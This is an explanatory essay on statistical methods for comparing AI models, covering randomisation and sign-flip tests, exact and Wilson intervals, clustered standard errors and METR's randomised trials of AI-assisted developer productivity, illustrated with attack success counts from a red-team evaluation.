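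The two results conflict logically only if we read a failure to reject as support for the null. The randomisation test is less likely to detect a real effect. Across all lotteries in the red-team example, Neyman's method rejects in 19% and the randomisation test in 6%. But some of Neyman's extra power comes from an approximation that doesn't hold with so few tasks. If nine attacks succeeded on both variants and eleven on neither, Neyman's method would raise a false alarm in 7% of lotteries instead of the intended 5%. Ding's comparisons also assume large samples, and Ding still considers the randomisation test useful for small ones.

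### A repair for the average null

The randomisation test can also reject too often when used for the average null. This can happen with graded scores and unequal groups, if scores vary more in the smaller group. The usual fix is to studentise the statistic by dividing the difference by Neyman's standard error, for the real data and every other split. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) recommends this. The p-value remains exact for the sharp null, and in large samples the test is also valid, though conservative, for the average null. *Randomization Inference* (2024) likewise reports finite-sample validity for the sharp null but only a large-sample result for the average null.

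Studentising cannot make the test exact in small samples, because a null hypothesis about the average effect doesn't determine the missing scores. The statistics that the evaluator recomputes are therefore not the ones that other lotteries would have produced. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) makes this point about experiments on groups of units. For the 20 red-team attacks, studentising would change nothing. Ding proves that when scores are 0 or 1, every test statistic is equivalent to the difference in success rates.

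### Turning the test into an interval

The sharp null can specify any effect for each task, not just zero, as long as the missing scores can be calculated from it. An evaluator can therefore test a range of values *c*, each time under the hypothesis that A's score exceeds B's by *c* on every task. The values of *c* with p-values of at least 0.05 form a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this test inversion.

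Suppose a developer grades the harm from eight attacks on a scale from 0 to 10. The four attacks on A score 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the four on B score 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the estimated difference is 4 points. To test whether A adds *c* points to every attack's score, the developer subtracts *c* from A's scores and runs the randomisation test. With only 70 ways to split the attacks, p is below 0.05 only if all of A's adjusted scores are above all of B's, or all are below. This happens when *c* is less than 1 or more than 7, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 7. Neyman's formula gives a narrower interval, from 2.2 to 5.8, but it relies on a normal approximation with only four attacks in each group. With six attacks split evenly, test inversion could not exclude any value of *c*, because p is never below 0.10.

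The interval's weak point is that it assumes the same effect on every task. If the effect varies, the interval's guarantee no longer applies to the average effect. Pass-or-fail scores almost never satisfy this assumption, so researchers have built exact intervals for them by testing all possible combinations of effects on the individual tasks.

### When the models answer randomly

If a model's responses vary from run to run, the sharp null of equal scores is literally false even when the two variants are identical. An attack with a 50% chance of success on both may, by luck, succeed on one and fail on the other. *Fisher's Randomization Test for Causality with General Types of Treatments* (Zhong, 2025) replaces this null with the hypothesis that the scores have the same joint probability distribution whichever assignment the lottery produces. When runs are independent, this means each attack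 has the same chance of success on A as on B.

The procedure and its guarantee stay the same under this null, because the 20 observed scores contain no information about which tasks went to which variant. All 184,756 splits therefore remain equally likely after the evaluator has seen the scores. Zhong also allows the units to be a random sample from a larger population, but the argument also holds for fixed tasks whose scores vary only from run to run.

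Because the evaluator knows the assignment probabilities, the runs do not have to be independent. A server fault that degraded every response on the day of the test would not invalidate the p-value, as long as it affected both variants alike. But if all of A's runs took place on Monday and all of B's on Tuesday, the random assignment would decide both the variant and the day, and a small p-value might reflect a faulty server on Tuesday rather than a difference between the variants.

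### Sign flips when every model attempts every task

In a crossed design, evaluators don't randomly assign tasks to models, but they often use a similar test. They take the difference between the two models' scores on each task and reverse its sign at random, as if swapping the labels A and B on that task. The p-value is the share of sign patterns that give an average difference at least as large as the observed one.

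The 20 attacks have about a million sign patterns, but the ten tasks on which both variants had the same result contribute zero either way. Only the ten discordant tasks matter, and eight of them favour the attacker on A. The calculation is therefore the same as for ten tosses of a fair coin:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{45 + 10 + 1}{1{,}024} \approx 0.11$$

There are 45 ways to get eight heads in ten tosses, 10 ways to get nine and one way to get ten. The number of discordant tasks limits how small p can be. With five discordant tasks, p cannot go below 0.06, whether the evaluation has 20 tasks or 2,000.

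The developer already knows that the difference on these tasks is exactly 30 points, so it's hard to see how it could have an 11% chance of arising by luck, as this p-value seems to imply. The sharp null is also certainly false, since it would allow no discordant tasks.

The 11% cannot be a probability about these 20 attacks. Ding derives the same coin-toss formula for matched-pair experiments, in which treatment is randomly assigned to one member of each pair. The crossed evaluation had no random assignment, so the calculation is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that on each task the observed pair of scores was as likely as the same pair with A and B swapped. That can be a claim about probability only if the scores could have come out differently, and they could not have, because the variants are deterministic and the tasks are fixed.

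The p-value makes sense if the 20 attacks are independent draws from a wider class. The null is then that attacks that work only on A are as common in that class as attacks that work only on B. Under this null, ten attacks that each work on only one model would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. The developer can therefore be certain that B is safer on these 20 attacks but have only weak evidence that it is safer against others like them.

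| Evaluation | Source of chance | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Split, deterministic models | The lottery | The variant changes no task's score |
| Split, random responses | The lottery and the runs | Each task has the same score distribution under both variants |
| Crossed, random responses | The runs | Each task has the same score distribution under both variants |
| Crossed, deterministic models | The draw of tasks | Discordant tasks favour either variant equally often in the wider class |

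The paired interval for new attacks barely excludes zero, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.04. The sign-flip test gives 0.11 for the same ten discordant tasks because it counts the possible sign assignments exactly and its p-values come in coarse steps. The tasks split 8 to 2, and a split of 9 to 1 would have given 0.02.

### Sign-flip tests in practice

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, argued for this test long before language models. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, start with two systems that each searched for documents on the same 50 topics and had average precision scores of 0.258 and 0.206. Under the null hypothesis, a single system produced both sets of results, and the labels A and B are arbitrary. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to relabel the results, so they sampled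 100,000 and got a p-value of 0.014.

They then compared several tests on 18,820 pairs of systems. The randomisation test, the t-test and the bootstrap largely agreed. The sign test, which counts only how many topics each system wins, often disagreed with them. In the first example it gave a p-value of 0.32, because it ignores the size of each win. With pass-or-fail scores, every win is the same size, so the sign test and the sign-flip test are identical.

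Smucker and colleagues recommend the randomisation test because it does not assume that topics are a random sample from a population. They consider that assumption unwarranted for most such research because the organisers of these evaluations selected the topics by hand. But the test still needs a source of chance. On one topic the two systems scored 0.499 and 0.577. The null hypothesis treats both scores as coming from a single system, which makes sense only if that system can give different results on the same topic, as a deterministic system cannot. If neither the systems nor the topics could have come out differently, the p-value describes a relabelling of the scores that could not have happened.

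*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the test with fewer independent units. It evaluates seven models on 136 tasks in which an agent has to configure and deploy working software. The tasks belong to 14 families whose members share much of their structure, so the test reverses the signs of a whole family at once. This leaves 2¹⁴, or 16,384, sign patterns, few enough to go through them all.

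Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 75.0% of the tasks and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 52.9%. Only 24 of the 16,384 patterns gave a difference at least that large, for a p-value of 0.0015. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 72.8%, and 9,728 patterns gave a difference at least as large as the one between it and Gemini 3.6 Flash, for a p-value of 0.59. The test assumes that model labels are exchangeable at the level of families. Regardless of the p-value, Gemini 3.6 Flash solved three more tasks than Claude Sonnet 5 in the recorded runs, but each model attempted each task only once, so the data do not show how much of any difference would persist in a second run.

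In the same benchmark, an engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23 of 25 tasks, while the model working alone solved 18. Only the seven tasks on which their results differed were informative for the test. The engineer won six of these, which gives a p-value of 0.125. Winning all seven would have given 0.016, but even then the test could not have separated the effect of the engineer's judgement from that of the better software tools in the human-directed setup.

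## Do the intervals keep their promise in small samples?

An interval's coverage depends on both its target and what varies between repetitions. Suppose the difference between the two variants on the 20 red-team attacks is 30 points, and a developer randomly assigns half the attacks to each variant. Neyman's 95% interval contains that difference in 98.7% of the 184,756 possible splits. If each repetition also draws 20 new attacks from a class in which attacks succeed 60% of the time on A and 30% on B, the same formula gives an interval that contains the class's 30-point difference only 93.4% of the time.

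Neyman's standard error is too large for the fixed-task target, which more than makes up for the inaccuracy of the bell-curve approximation. It is not too large for the superpopulation target, so the same inaccuracy lowers coverage below 95%.

### Normal intervals with few tasks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage for the textbook interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew 100 values of a model's true accuracy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each value they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

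Bowyer and colleagues take the superpopulation view in these simulations, although they don't use the term. Every answer is an independent draw with the same chance of being right, and the target is that chance, not the average over a particular list of questions. In a second simulation, with questions in related groups, they also draw new success rates for the groups in each repetition.

With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. In the same set-up, the exact average coverage falls to about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three.

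Most of the shortfall comes from evaluations where the model gets every question right or every question wrong. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. When true accuracy is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens in 2 out of 11 evaluations with ten questions, but only 2 out of 101 with a hundred. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use, along with others that extended below 0% or above 100%.

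For a single model's accuracy, they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every accuracy *p* compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that *p* itself would imply, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This standard error is positive even when the observed score is 0. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely, then updates on the results. Both came close to their nominal coverage at every sample size. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores, did about as badly as the textbook interval, because if a model fails all ten questions, every resample contains only failures and the interval has zero width.

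The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with other distributions and with accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage was generally at least as high as the textbook interval's.

The choice of method matters less when the observed success rate is well away from 0% and 100%. Variant A's 12 successes in 20 attacks give a textbook interval of 38% to 82% and a Wilson interval of 39% to 78%.

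### Comparing two models on the same tasks

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested a wider range of methods for evaluations with 15 to 100 items. The tests used synthetic scores and random subsets of real results from large benchmarks, so their findings are also mainly evidence about generalising beyond the items drawn. The resulting software, evalstats, automatically chooses a method based on the type of data and the sample size.

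Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for one model's pass-or-fail scores. For comparing two models on the same items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two discordant counts before applying a normal-approximation formula. It had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose, and it ran much faster. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every setting, and for paired pass-or-fail scores none reached 95% coverage even with 100 items.

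The correction changes the conclusion for the red-team attacks. When both variants attempt all 20, eight attacks succeed only on A and two only on B. The usual paired interval for the wider class runs from about 1 to 59 points. The Bonett–Price interval, which treats the counts as nine and three out of 22, runs from about −1 to 56 points and so includes zero. This is consistent with the sign-flip test's p-value of 0.11.

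evalstats reports no statistics at all below 15 items. Arawjo describes this cut-off as only loosely based on the simulations, which found false positives hardest to control at that size without losing power. An evaluator with ten tasks would have to use another tool. Arawjo has also not yet validated the software's intervals for comparisons in which each item goes to only one condition, as in a split design.

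### Zero successful attacks in ten tasks

Suppose a developer runs ten attacks once each on a new variant and none succeeds. The textbook interval for the attack success rate is then 0% to 0%, which would mean that ten failed attacks are enough to prove the variant immune.

An exact interval asks how high the success rate could be without making ten failures too surprising. If every attack had the same chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of ten failures would be $(1-p)^{10}$. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the upper limit solves

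$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.31$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact in the sense that its coverage never falls below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The table compares the methods for ten attacks, and its last column gives their coverage when every attack has a 10% chance of succeeding.

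| Method | 95% interval after 0 successes in 10 | Coverage at a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (normal) | 0% to 0% | 65% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 93% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 0.2% to 28% | 93% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 31% | 99% |

The Bayesian interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so after ten failed attacks it excludes a true rate of zero. It would be wrong every time for a variant that really does resist all ten attacks. A version that kept the most probable rates instead would start at 0%.

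The 31% limit also holds for the fixed-task target, even though the ten attacks may have quite different chances of success. Let $p_i$ be the chance for attack *i* and $\bar p$ the average over the ten. If the runs are independent, the probability that all ten fail is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i) \le (1-\bar p)^{10}$$

The inequality holds because the geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never larger than their ordinary average. For a given average chance of success, ten failures are therefore most likely when all the attacks have the same chance. If the average were above 31%, ten failures would happen less than 2.5% of the time, however the chances varied between attacks.

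For counts above zero, Ye uses a 1956 theorem by Wassily Hoeffding to show that an exact binomial test keeps its error rate even when tasks have different success probabilities, provided its cut-offs are at least one success away from the expected count.

For a fixed list of attacks, the limit can be far too cautious. If the variant always responds the same way to a given attack, ten failures show that the average success rate on these ten is exactly zero. Repeating the runs helps an evaluator who doesn't know whether the responses vary. If each attack fails ten times out of ten, the same argument applied to all 100 runs lowers the fixed-task limit from 31% to 3.6%. But the superpopulation limit stays at 31%. If 31% of the attacks in the wider class always succeeded and the rest never did, ten random draws would include no successful attacks about 2.5% of the time, and rerunning those ten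 could not reveal the ones that succeed.

The developer can lower the superpopulation limit only by testing more attacks. It would need 72 different attacks without a success to bring the limit below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%.

Neither limit applies to attacks outside the class the ten were drawn from, such as a technique nobody on the red team thought of. Even within the class, some attacks can work every time while the average stays low. If one attack in a hundred always worked, ten random draws would miss all such attacks 90% of the time, and a real attacker could keep trying until one worked.

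### Many runs on a fixed benchmark

When the tasks are fixed, an interval's coverage also depends on how the success probabilities vary across tasks. Suppose ten attacks have an average success probability of 10% and the evaluator runs each once. If every attack has a 10% chance, the textbook interval covers the average 65% of the time. If one attack always succeeds and the others never do, the score is 10% on every repetition and the interval always covers the average. With only one run per attack, the evaluator cannot distinguish these cases.

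The fixed-task formula, which uses only run-to-run variation, doesn't solve the problem either when there are few runs. With two runs per attack and a 10% chance of success on each run, there is about a 14% chance that no attack gives mixed results, which again makes the estimated standard error zero.

Ye studied coverage for fixed benchmarks with many more runs, from 32 to 512 per problem. The simulations fixed the success probabilities of 250, 1,000 or 4,000 problems and repeated only the runs. Ye's main target was roughly the share of problems that a model can solve at all. A problem counts fully if its success probability is at least a small threshold, such as 1%, and partially if the probability is lower.

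Intervals designed for randomly drawn problems captured this target in every simulated repetition. To measure their excess width, Ye compared two versions of the same method. One version counted differences between problems as sampling noise, while the other counted only run-to-run variation. The first version gave wider intervals in all 135 simulation settings, typically about 2.4 times as wide.

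Each setting had only 15 to 30 repetitions, so perfect coverage is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the same calculation as for the ten failed attacks, perfect coverage in 30 repetitions is compatible with a true coverage of 88%. Ye's proof for several of these methods is stronger evidence, and it holds for any fixed set of success probabilities.

Intervals from a bootstrap that treated each problem's observed success rate as its true probability covered the target too rarely in 41 of the 135 settings, mostly those with the fewest runs. The estimate itself is biased, and redrawing problems does not correct the bias. For example, if a problem has a 1% chance of success, just enough to count as solvable, the model has a 72% chance of failing every time in 32 runs, and the estimate then counts the problem as unsolvable.

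The same thing happened with real data. Ye resampled from 10,000 stored answers per problem, for eight combinations of a model and a mathematics benchmark. The bootstrap's lowest coverage among the eight was 0% with 32 runs per problem, 2% with 128 and 70% with 512.

This evidence does not show that a bootstrap interval for an ordinary average score is too narrow on a fixed benchmark. The observed success rate does not have this bias as an estimate of the average. For the 99 coding problems that Zhou and colleagues tested, intervals from resampling both problems and runs were about four times as wide as needed to estimate the average on that fixed benchmark.

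### Exact intervals for a split evaluation

Test inversion gives an exact interval for a split evaluation if the effect is the same on every task, but this is almost never true when scores are pass-or-fail. Rigdon and Hudgens (2015) drop this assumption and try every way of filling in the missing scores. Li and Ding (2015) describe their method and give a faster version in *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome*.

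Suppose the attack succeeds in 6 of the 10 tasks run on A and 3 of the 10 run on B. The 20 missing scores can be filled in about a million ways, but only the number of tasks of each type matters. The attack might also have succeeded on B in anywhere from zero to six of the six tasks where it succeeded on A, which gives seven possibilities. The four failures on A give five, the three successes on B give four, and the seven failures on B give eight, so there are 7 × 5 × 4 × 8 = 1,120 combinations to check.

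Each combination specifies a complete table of potential outcomes and therefore a true average difference. The evaluator runs a randomisation test on each table, calculating how often the lottery would produce an estimate at least as far from that difference as the observed estimate of 30 points is. If this happens in at least 5% of lotteries, the evaluator keeps the table. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest average difference among the tables kept. Whatever the true table is, the test rejects it in at most 5% of lotteries, so the interval has at least 95% coverage for these 20 tasks without a bell-curve approximation.

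For 6 and 3 successes, the exact interval runs from −15 to 60 points, compared with −35 to 65 from the observed scores alone.

| Successes on A and B, out of 10 each | Possible given the observed scores | Exact 95% interval | Neyman's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | −40 to 60 points | −20 to 50 points | −25 to 65 points |
| 6 and 3 | −35 to 65 points | −15 to 60 points | −14 to 74 points |
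| 8 and 3 | −25 to 75 points | 0 to 75 points | 10 to 90 points |

Li and Ding report the exact interval in the first row. With ten tasks per variant, all three exact intervals are 70 to 75 points wide. They are still narrower than Neyman's intervals, partly because Neyman's formula doesn't account for the limits that the observed scores place on the difference. In every row, Neyman's interval includes differences that are impossible on these 20 tasks.

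An exact guarantee can make it harder to rule out zero. In the last row, Neyman's interval excludes zero but the exact interval does not. An average difference of zero includes the case in which the variant changes no task's score, called the sharp null. Fisher's randomisation test of the sharp null gives a p-value of 0.07, and the exact interval must include zero whenever that test fails to reject.

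The width also depends on how the evaluator assigns tasks. *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) considers a separate coin toss for each task, which does not guarantee equal groups. For the same results, 6 successes out of ten in one group and 4 out of ten in the other, the exact interval under coin tosses runs from −35 to 60 points. That is 25 points wider than the interval of −20 to 50 when the group sizes are fixed in advance.

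Computing time is no longer an obstacle. With 6 successes in one group of ten and 4 in the other, Rigdon and Hudgens's method needs 1,225 randomisation tests and Li and Ding's needs 308. Zhang's method needs eight for the coin-toss design.

Zhang also compared exact and normal intervals in simulations that kept the units fixed and repeated only the coin tosses. The treatment had no effect on any unit, so effect variation could not make the normal interval conservative. When half of the 50 units would succeed under either treatment, the normal interval covered the true difference 96% of the time. When only 8% would, its coverage fell to 88%. The exact interval then covered the difference in nearly every simulation, but it was typically 54 percentage points wide, compared with 31 for the normal interval. Evaluations of well-defended models may resemble this second case, since few attacks succeed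 on either variant.

The exact guarantee applies only to the tasks in the evaluation, with the scores treated as fixed. The upper limit of 60 points for 6 and 3 successes depends on the evaluator knowing half of the 40 potential outcomes. For new attacks, the evaluator knows none of the potential outcomes, so the developer needs an interval designed for the superpopulation target.

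## What changes when tasks come in groups or people carry them out?

Treating the 20 red-team attacks as 20 separate units is often unrealistic. Several attacks may use the same technique, several questions may refer to the same passage, and one person may carry out many of the tasks. The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlated scores within a group. Some claims need this correction, but for others it makes the interval far too wide.

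### Two reasons to cluster

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to cluster. The first is that the researcher sampled whole groups from a larger set and wants to draw a conclusion about that set. The second is that whole groups received the same treatment. If neither applies, clustering is unnecessary, even if scores within a group are strongly correlated.

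Miller's recommendation to cluster is about sampled groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. The clustered formula adds up how far the scores on each passage's questions lie from the overall average, then squares each passage's total:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}, \qquad D_c = \sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar s)$$

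Here $s_i$ is the score on question *i*, *n* is the number of questions and $D_c$ is the total for passage *c*. If scores within a passage are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If scores within a passage are identical, the deviations don't cancel and each passage counts as a single observation.

Miller found that accounting for clustering roughly tripled a model's standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. For a claim about new passages, the 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The increase was 88% on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and 10% on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage.

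These increases apply only to claims about a wider population of passages. An evaluator who wants a model's average on DROP itself already has every passage, so differences between passages add no uncertainty. The evaluator cannot determine from the scores which claim to make. As Abadie and colleagues point out, information about whether the sample leaves out some groups has to come from outside the sample.

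Clustering standard errors can make them far too large when the evaluator randomises tasks one by one inside groups. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in the first version of *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, simulated a population of ten million units in 100 groups. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the others. They assigned treatment to each unit separately and sampled 1% of the units at random, about 1,000 from each group. Ordinary 95% intervals had accurate coverage. The clustered standard errors were more than ten times as large, so their intervals covered the true average effect too often.

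The clustered formula was too cautious because it treated the 100 groups as a small sample from many more. When the study includes every group and the groups are the same size, the clustered variance is too large by about

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\tau_m-\tau)^2$$

where *M* is the number of groups, $\tau_m$ is the average effect in group *m* and τ is the overall average effect. This is roughly the variance that drawing *M* new groups would add. Neyman's estimator has the same kind of excess for individual tasks.

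Assignment can also be partly clustered. In US census data on 2.6 million people, Abadie and colleagues compared the earnings of people with and without some college education. College attendance varies between states, but every state has people of both kinds. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012 and the clustered one 0.0269. Their estimator, which accounts for the data covering every state, gave 0.0035. A company that lets each office decide how many of its staff get an AI assistant would produce data of this kind. But the new estimator needs many treated and untreated units in each group, so it would not help with 20 attacks.

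### Using similar tasks to improve the lottery

An evaluator can also use groups of similar tasks to reduce uncertainty. In this method, called blocking, the evaluator puts similar tasks into blocks before assigning them, then randomly splits each block evenly between the variants.

Suppose the 20 attacks are ten techniques, each in two wordings that always get the same results. Two techniques succeed on both variants, four only on A, one only on B and three on neither. The developer tosses a coin for each technique to decide which wording goes to A and which to B. Because the wording doesn't affect the result, six of the ten attacks on A and three of the ten on B succeed under every assignment, so the estimated difference is always 30 points.

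| How the developer uses the ten pairs | Standard error for these 20 attacks | Standard error for new techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Both variants attempt all 20 attacks | 0 | 21.3 points |
| One attack from each pair goes to each variant | 0 | 21.3 points |
| The lottery ignores the pairs | 16.1 points | 26.7 points |
| Both attacks in a pair go to the same variant | 23.3 points | 31.6 points |

The last column assumes that the developer drew the ten techniques at random from a wider population. The standard error is then 21.3 points even when both variants attempt everything, compared with 14.7 for 20 unrelated attacks. Clustered assignment, in the last row, increases the uncertainty for both targets because it randomizes only ten units.

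Real pairs are never this well matched. For a pair of tasks *i* and *j*, swapping the assignments changes the pair's estimated difference by the gap between $a_i + b_i$ and $a_j + b_j$, where *a* and *b* are a task's scores under A and B. With *m* pairs, the fixed-task variance is therefore

$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\frac{\big[(a_i+b_i)-(a_j+b_j)\big]^2}{4}$$

So the evaluator should pair tasks that are about equally hard across the two variants combined. If four of the ten pairs joined an attack that works on only one variant with an attack that works on both or neither, and the other six pairs matched, the standard error would be 10.0 points. Pairing attacks at random would leave it at 16.1 points on average, so a poor guess about difficulty does little harm.

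Pairing makes the uncertainty harder to estimate. Each pair has only one task per variant, so the developer cannot measure how much the result would change if the two tasks swapped variants. The usual estimate, based on the spread of the ten pair differences, is 21.3 points here, although the true fixed-task value is zero. Blocks of four tasks, two per variant, would let the developer estimate the variance within each block.

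A randomisation test also has to follow the design by reshuffling only within pairs. That leaves 1,024 possible assignments instead of 184,756. Only five of the pairs have unequal scores, four of them in A's favour, so the p-value is 0.375.

### A coin toss for each of 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from their own work, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

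Becker and colleagues first tried blocking, on 25 early tasks. They gave it up because the developers' task lists were too short, and used the forecasts in the analysis instead. Their regression was

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time the developer reported, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and $F_i$ is the forecast for working without AI. Taking logarithms turns the effect into a percentage, $e^\beta - 1$.

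Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but the coin tosses had given that group slightly harder tasks, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. The regression adjusted for the forecasts and gave an estimated slowdown of 19%. This adjustment was safe because the developers made the forecasts before the coin tosses, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts.

The 95% interval runs from +2% to +39%. On the log scale, the estimated effect is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.08. Becker and colleagues used HC3 standard errors, which allow the spread of completion times to differ between tasks and are slightly larger than HC2 standard errors, which reproduce Neyman's formula. Excluding the 25 blocked tasks left the slowdown at 20%.

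The comparison measures the effect of allowing developers to use AI. In 16% of the labelled screen recordings of tasks with AI allowed, the developer did not use it. The result is for large projects that the developers knew well and for the AI tools of February to June 2025 (mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet), so it does not describe the effect of current AI.

### These 16 developers or developers in general

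Becker and colleagues did not cluster their standard errors by developer, though many analysts would, because tasks by the same developer form a natural group. They explain in a footnote that they did not select developers at random and that they assigned AI access task by task. Under those conditions, clustering is not necessarily needed by the argument of Abadie and colleagues, even if one developer's times tend to be correlated. They add that clustering is appropriate if one is willing to treat the developers as a random sample.

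The footnote is in effect a choice of which developers to make a claim about. The HC3 interval suits a claim about the average effect for these 16 people on the tasks they submitted. A claim about similar developers has to allow for how another 16 might gain more from AI, or lose more.

This second kind of uncertainty could matter a lot. Suppose developers' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.32 on the log scale, so that AI made one fairly typical developer 13% faster and another 63% slower. Drawing 16 new developers would add about 0.32²/16 to the variance, roughly doubling it. The 95% interval would run from −4% to +48% and no longer exclude zero.

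The spread appears smaller in the trial's own data. Becker and colleagues found that clustering by developer gave intervals similar to those from HC3. A bootstrap that redrew developers, then tasks within each developer, gave somewhat wider intervals because some samples contained several copies of a developer whom AI slowed a lot, while others omitted that developer.

Part of the extra width is probably an artefact. A developer's observed average already includes chance variation in which tasks they did under each condition, and redrawing the tasks adds that variation a second time. But with only 16 developers, any estimate of how much they differ is rough.

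No formula can correct for how the developers entered the trial. The researchers recruited through professional networks, online communities and outreach to active contributors. They narrowed 51 people who completed an interest survey to about 20, several of whom dropped out early. People who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part, since they would have to work without it on half of their tasks.

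### Tasks withheld before assignment and tasks abandoned after it

This reluctance had become a serious problem by the time METR repeated the trial. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) gave separate estimates for returning and new developers.

| Developers | Change in completion time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
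|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point towards a speedup, but neither interval excludes zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of which people and tasks were missing. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

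Withholding tasks before the lottery changes which difference it estimates. Suppose that, before the developer runs the lottery, somebody removes four of the eight attacks that succeed only on A. Among the remaining 16 attacks, the success rates are 50% on A and 37.5% on B. The lottery still gives an unbiased estimate of that 12.5-point difference, but the difference on the original list was 30 points. The fixed-task interval is valid for the shorter list, but it doesn't show that attacks are missing.

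In METR's case, the missing tasks were probably those that AI would have sped up the most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers were more likely to withhold tasks of that kind, the average speedup on the submitted tasks understates the average on all their work. METR therefore thinks the raw estimates are likely a lower bound on the speedup.

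Abandoning a task after the coin toss is worse, because it can bias the estimate even for the tasks on the list. Suppose human attackers give up on half of their failing attacks on B and record no result for them. B's ten attacks then yield, on average, three successes and 3.5 recorded failures. B's success rate appears to be 46% instead of 30%, and the estimated difference shrinks from 30 points to about 14. The two groups were comparable after the coin toss, but the attackers then removed failures from only one of them. Adding more attacks would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

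In the original trial, developers failed to finish seven tasks assigned to the condition without AI (about 6%) and six assigned to the condition with it (about 4%). They deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the work proved too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these and found no sign that AI access was the reason. Developers who finished everything they had committed to showed a 21% slowdown, which is reassuringly close to the main result, although these developers are a selected group.

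METR reports clearer cases in the later trial, where some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks would have taken a long time, leaving them out makes work without AI look faster than it was. METR judged this problem less severe than those caused by missing people and withheld tasks.

Time had also become hard to measure because some developers worked on other things while an AI agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method "now unreliable" but reports that the new data suggest recent models speed developers up.

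### Measuring the effect without letting people choose the tasks

METR has since tried a design in which participants cannot choose the task. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 30 November 2026), everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

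Nobody could withhold a task in this pilot, and nobody had to work without AI. The people are now the units of assignment, so the uncertainty depends on how many people took part and how much they differ. But with only one task, we can't estimate how much the speedup varies between tasks, and even a precise interval would describe only the gain on this one script.

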